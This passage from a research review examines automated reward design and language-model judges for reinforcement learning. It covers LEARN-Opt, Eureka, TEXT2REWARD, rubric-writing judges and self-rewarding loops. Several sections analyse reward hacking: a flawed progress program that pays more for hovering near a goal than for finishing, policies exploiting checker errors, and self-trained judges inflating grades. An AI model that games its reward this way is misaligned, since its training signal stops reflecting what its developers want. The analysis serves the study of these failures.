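LEARN-Opt's best run beat Eureka's on three tasks and lost on two, even though LEARN-Opt had to generate its own definition of success. Most of the differences were within the margin of error. But each system's average run was worse than the original reward on all five tasks.

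The comparison with Eureka also needs some care, because Cardenoso and Caarls gave Eureka a smaller model than Ma and colleagues had used, and half as many candidates per iteration. They attribute its collapse on the cabinet task to a mismatch between the goal and the source code in its prompt. LEARN-Opt worked from written descriptions that they had adapted from public documentation and the simulator's code. These descriptions can come close to stating the metric. For example, the pole description defines upright as an angle of zero, and the human-written metric is the squared difference from zero.

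### Who picked the best of ten runs?

Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that finding a good reward function takes several runs of LEARN-Opt. Someone who runs it ten times gets ten reward functions and has to pick one. In the experiment, the best run was defined as the one that scored highest on human-written metrics, so picking it required those metrics.

Choosing the best of ten runs makes a large difference. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean. LEARN-Opt's ten runs on the humanoid had a mean of 4.46 and a standard deviation of 0.52, so the expected best is about 5.26. The actual best was 5.42. On the cabinet task, the expected best is 0.43 and the actual best was 0.52. Much of the gap between the average and the best run is therefore expected when picking the best of ten. A run picked at random would on average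 give the much worse result in the last column.

Within each run, LEARN-Opt meets the intermediate reading of "without human-curated grounding", under which people may specify the task but not use a human-written score to choose among rewards. Its best-run results do not meet it, because they depend on using a human-written score to pick one reward out of ten. The analysers could perhaps have voted on the ten finalists as well, and testing that would have been more informative.

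The human metrics also influenced the system's design. To decide how many analysers to use, Cardenoso and Caarls took 150 sets of candidates from the ant, humanoid and cabinet tasks and checked how often the analysers' choice matched the choice based on the human metrics. Agreement improved up to three analysers and then levelled off. Giving each analyser more metrics made agreement worse, so they settled on one metric each. This is a mild form of human selection, since it fixed two settings and did not pick any particular reward, but all three tasks were also among the five in the main comparison.

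Cardenoso and Caarls also tested a variant of LEARN-Opt in which their own metrics replaced the analysers. The generator stayed the same, so this test comes close to directly measuring what a human-written selector adds. On new seeds, the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The average barely changed on the humanoid and cabinet tasks and got worse on the pole task.

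The human metrics seem to have helped mainly by preventing bad runs. With them, the standard deviation of the ant's speed fell from 2.50 to 0.41, but its best run was slower. With ten runs per task, these differences are suggestive at best. Selection is also limited by the quality of the rewards the generator writes. Even with the human metrics, the average run didn't beat the original reward on new seeds on any of the five tasks, although it came very close on the ant.

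A stronger generator might do better. Cardenoso and Caarls tried several other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder, and with almost all of them the average run did worse than the original reward. On the humanoid, the only setup whose best run beat the original reward used GPT-4.1 nano to write the rewards and a somewhat larger model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evaluate them. All of these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the poor average may be weak evidence of what current models can do.

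### Doing without a search

Selecting among candidate rewards would matter much less if a model's first reward were usually good enough. The best evidence that it is comes from *TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an older system built on GPT-4. The model writes a reward, a code interpreter catches errors for the model to fix, and a policy trains on the result. No fitness function compares candidates. On 13 of 17 robot-arm manipulation tasks, the policies did about as well as those trained on expert-written rewards, or better, even though Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards.

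People still did much of the work. Experts wrote a compact Python summary of each environment and explained useful functions. In some tests, the model also received an expert's reward function for a similar task, which helped noticeably on two of the harder tasks.

For tasks without an expert reward, such as making a one-legged robot do a backflip, Xie and colleagues judged success themselves by watching videos. They reported success rates between 94% and 100% on six such tasks. These rates show that the robots learned recognisable backflips, but the people who judged them had also built the system.

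Users could also comment on videos of a trained policy, and the model then rewrote the reward function. When the model had started from an expert's example, this feedback raised the success rate on a cube-stacking task from zero to almost 100% within two rounds. The feedback helped less when the model had no example.

An instruction for a four-legged robot to lie down didn't specify which way up it should be, so a user had to add that its back should be on top. Metrics that a model derives from the same instruction, as in LEARN-Opt, might also miss this ambiguity. A model could guess correctly that people rarely want a robot on its back, but it would be relying on what it learned from human text.

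Other systems automate this feedback. Cardenoso and Caarls describe CARD as having one component that writes the reward code and another that analyses the robot's recorded behaviour to improve that code. CARD still needs readable code for the environment, which a person normally writes. LLM4PG, another system in their review, turns recorded movements into text and asks a language model which of two attempts was better. The answers serve as labels for training a reward model.

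Rankings can also correct reward code. In an approach called self-alignment, a language model proposes the components of a reward and ranks the robot's attempts. An automatic procedure then adjusts the reward until its ranking matches the model's. Selecting a reward this way doesn't require a human-written score, but if the model consistently ranks bad attempts too high, the adjusted reward will too.

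### Tuning the parts of a reward

Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, splits a reward into components, such as speed and stability, and improves them separately. The model writes several versions of each component. A program then measures how similar they are, both as text and in meaning, and computes an uncertainty score

$$U=1-\max(S_{\text{text}},S_{\text{semantic}}).$$

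If the versions have a textual similarity of 0.6 and a semantic similarity of 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.1. The model rewrites the components whose uncertainty is high. The system then tunes each component's numerical settings by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next.

Mo tested the method on the same 29 tasks as Eureka. On the two-handed tasks, its success rate was 65.6%, compared with 55.3% for Eureka and 45.9% for the experts' rewards. On the nine standard tasks, its average normalised score was 5.62, compared with 2.66 for Eureka. The second comparison is less reliable than it looks, because one extreme score can dominate an average of nine. Eureka's cabinet reward scored 11.98, which alone would add 1.3 to such an average.

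These gains do not come from removing the human standard. The similarity score needs no human judgement, but it measures only whether the versions agree, and they may all share a mistake. The tuning requires a performance measure $J$ for each component, and Mo does not explain where these measures come from. If people write them, the system needs several fitness functions, whereas Eureka needed one.

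### A flaw in a progress program

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, ask GPT-4o for a program that measures how far a robot has got with its task. GPT-4o splits the task into stages and writes a formula for progress within each stage. One of the programs in the paper is for picking up an object and moving it to a goal. In condensed form it reads:

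```python
def progress(hand, obj, start, goal):
    if dist(hand, obj) > 0.3:            # stage 0: reach the object
        return 0 + 1 - dist(hand, obj) / dist(hand, start)
    elif height(obj) <= height(start):   # stage 1: grasp it
        return 1 + (height(hand) - height(start)) / 0.5
    elif dist(obj, goal) > tolerance:    # stage 2: carry it to the goal
        return 2 + 1 - dist(obj, goal) / dist(obj, start)
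    else:                                # stage 3: finished
        return 1.0
```

Here `start` is the object's initial position. Each stage begins one point above the previous one, so a finished task should score 4, but the last line gives it 1. As a result, a failed attempt can score higher than a successful one. If the robot holds its empty hand 0.25 metres above the object, the program puts it in the grasping stage and returns $1+0.25/0.5=1.5$. If the robot has carried the object 0.2 metres and stops 0.1 metres short of the goal, it gets $3-0.1/0.2=2.5$.

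If this number were the reward at every step, a policy could earn more by hovering near the goal than by finishing. This would be reward hacking, and a separate measure of success would reveal it. Because the reward is written as code, a careful reader could also spot the mistake, though nobody is likely to read 400 candidates that closely.

Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they used progress directly as the reward. The success rate rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. They don't link this result to the program above, although a flaw like the program's could cause it.

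Their full method avoids the problem by rewarding changes in progress. If $\Phi(s)$ is the progress in state $s$, the reward at each step is

$$r_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)+b_t,$$

where $b_t$ is a bonus that the robot gets only when the environment's own test says that the task is done. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the progress terms cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

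The policy doesn't affect the starting state $s_0$. The final state hardly matters either, because $\gamma^T$ is about 0.007 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 500 steps, which are among the settings in the paper. The progress terms therefore add almost the same total whatever the policy does. They can speed up learning by giving feedback along the way, but the bonus determines which policy is best, so a mistake like the one in the last line doesn't necessarily ruin the training.

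In the experiments, the method almost always succeeded at two difficult tasks, removing an object from a hole and standing a peg upright. The methods it was compared with succeeded less than 15% of the time.

However, the same calculation shows that GPT-4o's program contributes almost nothing to the goal. Without the bonus, every policy would earn nearly the same total reward, including one that did nothing. The benchmark supplies the test that triggers the bonus, and the environment summary that experts write for GPT-4o includes the success threshold, which requires the object to be within 0.07 of its target. Such a test is easy to write for moving a block, but much harder to write for a running style that people like to watch.

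## Language models as judges

When nobody can write a program that recognises good behaviour, a language model can grade the behaviour instead. The judge may be an ordinary chatbot with a suitable prompt or a model trained for grading. In both cases it stays fixed while the policy learns from its grades, unlike a judge that keeps training on its own judgements.

### From verdicts to rewards

| Method | What the judge receives | What it returns | Main cost |
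|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | The task and one output | A number, such as 0 to 5 | A call to the judge for every output during training |
| Pairwise preference | The task and two outputs | The better output, or a tie | Many comparisons, then training a reward model on them |
| Principles or rubric | The task, the outputs and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion, or one verdict based on all of them | Writing the criteria, and longer judgements |

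Direct scores need almost no preparation, but they require many calls to the judge. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 256 problems at every training step, which requires 8,192 verdicts per step. A single pass through their 248,000 problems requires about 8 million. Scores can also be too coarse. If the judge gives every answer in a group 4 out of 5, the policy learns nothing from that group, because group-based training relies on differences between scores.

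With pairwise preferences, the judge can make all its comparisons before the policy is trained. A small reward model, fitted to those comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, then scores the policy's behaviour during training. But the comparisons cover only the behaviour the judge was shown, and the policy may start to behave quite differently as it learns.

A rubric for a condolence letter might include questions such as whether the letter names the person who died and whether it avoids giving advice. The judge answers yes or no to each question, and the reward could be the share of yes answers. The answers are easier to inspect than a score alone, but a letter could meet every criterion and still be cold.

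### Judges for games and robots

*Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) used GPT-3 to rate an agent's behaviour in simple games and negotiations. The user wrote a prompt that described the desired behaviour or gave a few examples of it. One of the games was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Agents trained on GPT-3's ratings fitted the users' objectives better than agents trained on reward functions from supervised learning.

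If a language model knows enough to judge an agent, it might know enough to be the agent. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared the two uses in four domains:

- MiniWob-Hard, a set of five difficult tasks on web pages
- Wordle, the word-guessing game
- NetHack, a long dungeon game whose levels differ each time
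- MetaWorld, in which a simulated robot arm works from camera images.

GPT-4o chose every move in the direct-action setting, using step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and rounds of self-criticism. Klissarov and colleagues generated rewards with less capable open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained an agent on these rewards instead of the environment's own. All results are averages over ten random seeds.

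GPT-4o matched the trained agents on MiniWob-Hard but did poorly in the other three domains, probably in part because language models are bad at predicting what an action will do. When a model had to write out the next observation, it was right 65% of the time on MiniWob-Hard, 28% on Wordle and 0% on NetHack. A judge can often identify which of two situations is closer to the goal without making such predictions. However, the trained agents had also practiced extensively in each environment, unlike GPT-4o.

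Pairwise preferences were the only form of reward that worked in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but fell far behind on NetHack. Reward code came close to pairwise preferences only with a top closed model and either expert demonstrations or specialist knowledge of the domain. The worst method measured the similarity between the numerical representations of an observation and a written goal.

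Agents trained on the pairwise rewards scored 89.93 on average, against 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. The 89.93 average includes MetaWorld results obtained after the researchers fine-tuned the judge, and they don't claim that machine-made rewards are generally better. Still, they didn't use a human-written score to choose among candidate rewards, so the experiment largely qualifies as "without human-curated grounding" under the intermediate reading.

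The prompts contained a lot of human guidance. The NetHack prompt included an instruction to prefer agents that maximise the game's score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. That score was also the final measure. This counts as specifying the task, but it gives the judge much more guidance than "play NetHack well".

Pairwise judging can also make learning faster. In a small grid world where the agent needs a key to open a door, the environment gives a reward only at the end. A reward function derived from the judge's preferences also rewarded picking up the key and opening the door, and the agent learned in a fraction of the time.

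Experiments in NetHack showed a problem with collecting the judge's verdicts before training. An earlier system had divided the judge's reward by the cube of the number of times the agent had seen an observation, so a second sighting earned an eighth as much as the first. Klissarov and colleagues replaced this formula with a prompt that discouraged repetition. The prompt worked about as well, but only if the judge saw sequences of observations and kept comparing new behaviour during training. Performance collapsed when they collected the verdicts beforehand.

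### Constitutional AI and AI feedback

Training language models on a model's judgments goes back to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model used a list of human-written principles, the "constitution", to pick the less harmful of two replies.

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) recount in *Generative Reward Models* that the method matched or surpassed human feedback on harmlessness without any human harmlessness labels. They add that more capable models were much better at identifying harm, particularly when they reasoned step by step.

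Constitutional AI saves labour by replacing a separate human decision about every pair of replies with a short list of principles. It shows that people needn't grade each output, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can also leave out the criteria, because the model still judges every pair by principles that people wrote.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A generative reward model, unlike a conventional one, can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Mahan and colleagues tested how much this helps an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On UltraFeedback, a large set of paired answers to general instructions, the model picked the preferred answer 52.25% of the time when it had to respond immediately, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 67.75% when it reasoned first and the verdict was decided by majority vote over 32 attempts.

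Reward models trained on UltraFeedback's labels reached 73–74%. To bring the reasoning judge up to this level, Mahan and colleagues had it write many judgements and checked each against the label. Training it to imitate only the correct judgements gave 67.4%, which was no improvement. Training it to prefer reasoning that led to correct verdicts over reasoning that led to wrong ones gave 73.9%.

On types of tasks absent from the training data, the trained reasoning judges beat conventional reward models by 10–45%, but beat the untrained judge by only 2–6%. Most of their advantage over conventional reward models on these tasks therefore seems to come from abilities the model had before training on these labels.

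Mahan and colleagues describe their aim as matching human preferences, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 and are described in the title of the paper that introduced the dataset as "scaled AI feedback". The gap between 67.75% and 74% therefore measures how well a small judge reproduces a larger model's preferences, and it can't show that human labels are better than a machine's.

### Principles and rubrics that a model writes

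In Constitutional AI, people write the principles that the judge applies, and the next step is to have the judge write them too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether such principles help in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own, and 77.8% with principles filtered to keep those that had led to correct scores.

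Liu and colleagues conclude that self-generated principles barely help unless they are filtered, but their results for a smaller model, Gemma-2-27B, are less clear. On the same comparisons, the model's own unfiltered principles raised its accuracy from 59.1% to 64.0%, and the filtered ones raised it to 68.0%. The filter used the right answers, apparently for the test examples themselves, so the filtered results are closer to an upper limit than to what a judge could achieve on new cases.

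DeepSeek-GRM learns to write better principles for judging answers. For each question, the model writes principles, uses them to criticise the candidate answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. It earns a reward of 1 if the answer labelled as preferred gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise. No person writes or approves the principles, but the preference labels determine which ones training reinforces.

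The judge can also repeat the process with new principles and add up the scores. If it scores two answers 7 and 7, then 8 and 6, then 6 and 7, the totals are 21 and 20, so the first answer narrowly wins even though the first attempt was a tie. Another reward model, also trained with labels, can discard the attempts that look least reliable.

| Judge, all based on Gemma-2-27B | Average accuracy on four tests |
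|---|---|
| Prompt-style judge, trained on compatible data | 67.8% |
| Conventional reward model, trained on compatible data | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one attempt | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 attempts | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 attempts with filtering | 72.8% |

Without the principles, the single-attempt figure drops from 69.9% to 67.5%. The conventional model is still clearly better on the test where answers can be objectively right or wrong, scoring 66.7% against 63.2% for the best version of DeepSeek-GRM. DeepSeek-GRM's overall lead is also modest for a judge that does 32 times the work.

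Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, found the same weakness in rubrics. They gave two 8-billion-parameter judges, built on Tulu 3 and Qwen3, rubrics that the underlying models had written themselves. Each rubric was a list of yes-or-no questions with an explanation. On average the rubrics made little difference, but this average hid large effects in both directions, as the accuracy on 300 difficult comparisons shows:

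| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good by GPT-5 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad by GPT-5 | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 based its ratings partly on how well a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of the difference results from the rating method. But the drop below the first row shows that a bad rubric can lead a judge to the wrong verdict when it would otherwise have reached the correct one.

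Kawabata and Sugawara therefore train one model to write rubrics and another to assess whether they are reliable enough to use. For each pair of answers, they sample 16 rubrics and compute the judge's margin, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gives the preferred answer to the probability it gives the other. A rubric counts as helpful only if the margin with it is positive and larger than the margin without a rubric.

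Suppose the judge gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 when it has no rubric, which is a margin of $\ln(0.4/0.6)\approx-0.41$. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.48 improves the margin but doesn't count as helpful, because the judge still picks the wrong answer. A rubric that raises it to 0.7 does count, with a margin of about 0.85. A rubric that lowers it below 0.4 counts as misleading. The rubric writer learns to prefer the most helpful rubric to the most misleading one, and the judge learns to tell them apart. When the trained judge classifies a rubric as misleading, the system judges without a rubric.

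On four tests, this gave an average accuracy of 58.3% for Tulu 3 and 78.5% for Qwen3, compared with 55.0% and 74.7% for reasoning judges trained on the same preferences. Rubrics from a model four times as large gave 70.4% and 78.4%. The system thus made up for its rubric writer's smaller size with Qwen3 but not with Tulu 3. Kawabata and Sugawara did not compare these rubrics with human-written ones, so their results do not show how much a human author would add.

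Better judging also produced better policies. On AlpacaEval, which scores models by how often their answers beat a reference model's, training with the new judge raised the length-adjusted win rate from 19.0% to 25.0% for Tulu 3 and from 38.2% to 40.9% for Qwen3. But AlpacaEval's grader is also a language model, so a preference it shares with the new judge would look like an improvement.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a related design that alternates between training a rubric writer and training a judge, using preference pairs. A learned judge can still be exploited. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) reports that generated rubrics can reward answers that break the task's rules over honest ones.

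### Strong reasoning models as reward models

A judge that does well on a test of paired answers may still work poorly as a reward. Aggarwal and colleagues give an example from mathematics, where the judge only has to decide whether an answer is equivalent to a reference answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with each of three checkers on problems whose answers are complicated expressions. Before training, the model averaged 13.31 across their benchmarks.

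- With math-verify, a program that applies fixed rules, the score rose to 16.30.
- With general-verifier, a small language model trained for this job, it fell to 9.54.
- With GPT-OSS-120B, a large general-purpose model, it rose to 31.80.

Yet general-verifier had agreed with human judgements on 82.74% of a set of disputed answers, against 95.24% for GPT-OSS-120B. Both accepted over 90% of the correct answers in that set, but about 17% of the answers that general-verifier accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. A policy can learn to produce more of the wrong answers that a checker accepts, which may be why a modest difference in accuracy led to such different results. On simpler problems with mostly numerical answers, the choice of checker hardly mattered.

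For tasks without a reference answer, Aggarwal and colleagues propose training a strong reasoning model as the judge. They sample answers from the policy they want to improve, have an even stronger model rate them, and train the judge to reproduce the ratings. The judge then compares the policy's new answers and supplies the reward. A judge trained this way worked better than one trained on other models' answers and better than GPT-OSS-120B with only a prompt.

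In the main comparison, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge did better on both mathematics and open-ended instructions than policies trained with a conventional reward model or with math-verify. The gains were largest on problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. However, the conventional reward model had only 8 billion parameters, so part of the advantage may come from the judge's size.

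Aggarwal and colleagues also found that the judge has to be clearly more capable than the policy. The method therefore suits a developer who wants to improve a small model and already has a large one, but it is less useful for improving the most capable model available, because no stronger judge exists.

### Agents that choose the reward model

In all these systems, somebody picks the judge. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives that job to an agent built on GPT-5. The agent starts with one general reward model. For each new kind of task, it decides whether any tool it already has is suitable. If not, it either searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a specialised reward model or writes a checking program in Python. The new tool must pass an automatic test before the agent can use it.

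Feng and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and conversation. The average scores were as follows.

| Reward used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.81 | 29.12 |
| One conventional reward model (Skywork, Llama version) | 23.47 | 29.25 |
| Human-designed reward for each task | 33.56 | 44.40 |
| GPT-5 scoring every answer | 39.89 | 45.85 |
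| RLAR | 41.73 | 47.16 |

RLAR also used less compute than GPT-5 scoring, with 23.7 million tokens instead of about 120 million and 72 hours of GPU time instead of 288. Once a tool is in the collection, it can score answers without another call to GPT-5.

The human-designed reward was a weak baseline for Llama, because training on it made the model worse. It was also only partly human-designed, since it combined answer matching and unit tests with existing reward models for translation and conversation. Qwen policies trained on three of the conventional reward models scored zero on one set of school mathematics problems because they wrote the final answer in the format of another dataset. GPT-5 graded the translations and conversations in the final tests, which may favour policies whose rewards came from GPT-5.

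A separate experiment tested only the choice of reward model. For each of 400 prompts from a reward model benchmark, an agent read descriptions of 50 reward models and predicted which would pick the best answer. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, the chosen model was right 90.44% of the time, compared with 87.19% for the best single model and 78.39% for a random choice. Averaging the scores of all 50 models identified the best answer only 51.51% of the time, so adding more judges did not cancel their errors.

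Here a language model selects the reward model, as a human curator would, and does somewhat better than always using the top model on the leaderboard. That counts against the claim that only a person can select among rewards. But the reward models it chooses from are themselves products of human curation, because developers commonly train them on preference data and then describe their strengths for users. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the agent relies on these descriptions and that a misleading one could lead it to choose badly.

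### What remains human

Most of these judges had already been through post-training. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the Llama model in Mahan and colleagues' experiments are all assistants that their developers trained using human preferences. Using one of them as a judge requires no new labels, which satisfies the weakest reading of "without human-curated grounding". It fails some of the stricter readings, and it is doubtful whether it satisfies the others.

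Some recent work deliberately reintroduces human judgement. *EnGRICH* (2026) starts from human-written critiques. A language model turns each critique into a reference rubric, and a rubric writer learns to produce similar rubrics from the task input alone. A second component learns to check critiques against such rubrics and then stays fixed while the judge trains. People no longer have to critique each new case, but their earlier critiques still shape the reward.

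The cleanest test would use a judge that had only been pretrained. In these papers, however, "base" often just means the model before the researchers' own training. Mahan and colleagues' "base" judge is an instruction-tuned Llama, and one of the two "base models" in Kawabata and Sugawara's comparison is the ordinary release of Qwen3-8B. The other, Tulu3-8B-SFT, was trained to imitate example answers but not given Tulu's later preference training.

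Without further training, the Tulu judge averaged 45.3% on the four tests. On one of them, where a verdict counts only if it is right with the two responses in either order, it scored 22.7%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on 5,000 preference labels raised its average to 55.0%. Qwen3-8B averaged 75.0% before training on the same labels and 74.7% after. Perhaps Qwen had already learned what the labels contained during its earlier post-training, but it is also a stronger model in other ways, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

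PaliGemma, which judged the robot images for Klissarov and colleagues, probably comes closest to a base model, since its developers designed it as a starting point for further training. On a task in which the robot sweeps an object into a target, its preferences led to a success rate of only 15%. After Klissarov and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o, the success rate rose considerably. The captions described each image without saying which was better. The low initial success rate on this task therefore seems to have come from PaliGemma's difficulty recognizing what the robot had done, rather than from a lack of information about people's preferences.

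## Reward models trained on labels the model makes itself

Unlike the fixed judges in the previous section, a judge can also keep learning by training on its own verdicts. This requires few or no new human labels, and the judge might improve along with the policy. But if the judge has a consistent bias, its labels will be biased too, and training on them could make the bias worse.

### A model that grades its own answers

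Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a single model as both policy and judge. They took the pretrained Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned it on a small amount of human data, and then repeated five steps:

1. Another chatbot, Llama 2-Chat, writes new prompts.
2. The model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5. It does this three times, and the average is the answer's score.
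4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair.
5. The model trains on the pairs by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones and needs no separate reward model.

Two rounds of training raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.94% to 20.44%, with GPT-4 as the grader. The model also became slightly better at judging answers. It agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of answer pairs, up from 78.7%, even though the new training data contained hardly any examples of grading.

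Human rankings, used before the loop began, improved the judge much more than self-training did. After training on 3,200 human-written answers alone, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues then added 1,630 examples of the model's own grading, selected because they ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had. This raised agreement by 13.6 points, while the two rounds of self-training together added 3 points.

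The choice of grading prompt also mattered. Yuan and colleagues tried several before settling on one that awards points for five qualities, such as relevance and clarity. With one of the alternatives, the early model agreed with human rankings on only 26.6% of pairs. They also had Claude 2 compare saved stages of training to decide when to stop, so some of the curation came from a commercial chatbot.

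The average answer more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the higher win rate, since judges tend to favour long answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggest the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. A year later, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) still described existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, and proposed that the model grade each step of its reasoning instead of the whole answer.

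### Judging the judgements

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the judge improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a way to train it directly. The starting model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, trained further on the earlier paper's grading examples. It writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each answer 11 times. It then takes the answer whose grades vary most, compares its judgements of that answer in pairs, and picks one of each pair as more accurate. The best and worst judgements become a training pair for the judge.

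To stop answers from growing longer, the researchers chose the shortest of the answers scoring near the top and rejected the longest of those near the bottom. After four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so comparing judgements added about four points.

One of the paper's tests counts against the need for an outside curator. When Starling-RM-34B, a much larger external reward model, chose the answer pairs, the win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model chose its own. Starling's independence from the policy was evidently not enough to make it a good judge, and the researchers suspect that it favoured long answers.

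But the judge's own training soon went wrong. The model chose the judgement with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. This trained the judge to give higher grades. Its average grade for answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although those answers had not improved. With so many near the maximum, the grades barely separated good answers from mediocre ones, and the last two rounds trained only the policy.

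This kind of drift is easy to detect without human labels, because a program can have the judge regrade the same answers after every round. A shift toward grading flattery above accuracy would be harder to detect if the judge's average grade stayed the same.

### Growing a reward model from a small seed

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) applies self-training to a separate reward model, then uses that model to train a policy. The reward model first learns from 15% of the labels in a preference dataset. It then estimates the probability that each answer in the remaining pairs is good. The system adds a pair to the training data if one answer gets more than 0.55 and the other less than 0.45. If too few pairs qualify, it uses pairs whose probabilities differ by at least 0.3, and it stops when it runs out of those too.

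This raised the accuracy of a Llama 3 8B reward model from 56.9% to 68.6% on HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between chatbot replies. Training on all the labels gave 70.5%. The average gain across four datasets and three models was 7.88 points. Huang and colleagues describe the full datasets as human-annotated, although GPT-4 labeled one of the four, UltraFeedback.

The HH-RLHF result suggests that a few labels can lead to a large improvement. After training on the seed labels, the reward model was only 7 points above chance, but it gained nearly 12 more without being given any more labels. Perhaps the seed labels mainly determined which distinction the model used, and most of its ability to make that distinction came from pretraining.

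The first round of self-training helped most, adding 4.54 points on average. The second added least and sometimes lowered accuracy, because it selected more pairs of the same easy kind. Moving to harder pairs in the third round brought further gains.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the reward model's accuracy converges to at least its starting level. However, the proof assumes that the model's confident labels are right more than half the time in every round, which would stop being true if the loop collapsed. Their experiments test this assumption only weakly, because the unlabelled pairs came from the same datasets as the seed and the reward model never labelled answers from a policy trained against it.

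### How label errors compound

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bad labels a self-rewarding loop can tolerate. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions and treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct. At the start, 84.8% of the model's verdicts on its own answers matched GPT-5's. They then flipped some of the matching verdicts at random and ran three rounds of training. Answer quality in the table is the average reward GPT-5 gave the model's answers. This average was 89.9% at the start.

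| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (nothing flipped) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| about 76% | −6.1 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

A judge that was right almost three times in four therefore made the policy considerably worse. Nearly all the damage after the first round came from retraining the judge on its own verdicts. Zhu and colleagues found this by repeating the experiment with a judge that stayed fixed after the first round. With 72.1% initial agreement, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points in later rounds if the judge kept training, but by only 0.1 points if it didn't.

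Developers can remedy this failure without human labels by freezing the judge. But a frozen judge can't improve, and the judge's improvement was the main attraction of the loop. The point at which training starts to do harm also depends on the model and the task. To tell whether training has passed that point, developers need an outside judge, as Zhu and colleagues needed GPT-5.

The exact figures may not apply to ordinary training, where a judge's errors follow patterns instead of being random, and patterned errors could well be worse. Zhu and colleagues found that changing only the prompts that entered the loop could make it collapse. The guarantees in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offer limited reassurance because they assume the reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer. Training on that reward is closer to sharpening, which concentrates probability on answers the model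 already favours, than to learning from a judge's verdicts.

### Labels that predict one another

Unlike the three previous loops, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) starts without human labels. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* and applied it to pretrained models with no post-training. They give the model a set of claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and ICM searches for a True or False label for each. A reward model can then train on these labels.

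ICM gives a set of labelled claims $D$ the score

$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)-\mathcal{I}(D).$$

The term $\mathcal{P}(D)$ is mutual predictability. The pretrained model reads every claim and label except one and gives a probability for the missing label. Repeating this for each claim and adding the logarithms gives

$$\mathcal{P}(D)=\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big),$$

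where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ its label. The sum is high when all the labels seem to follow from one idea that the model understands. The other term, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, counts logical conflicts:

$$\mathcal{I}(D)=\sum_i\sum_j c(x_i,y_i,x_j,y_j),$$

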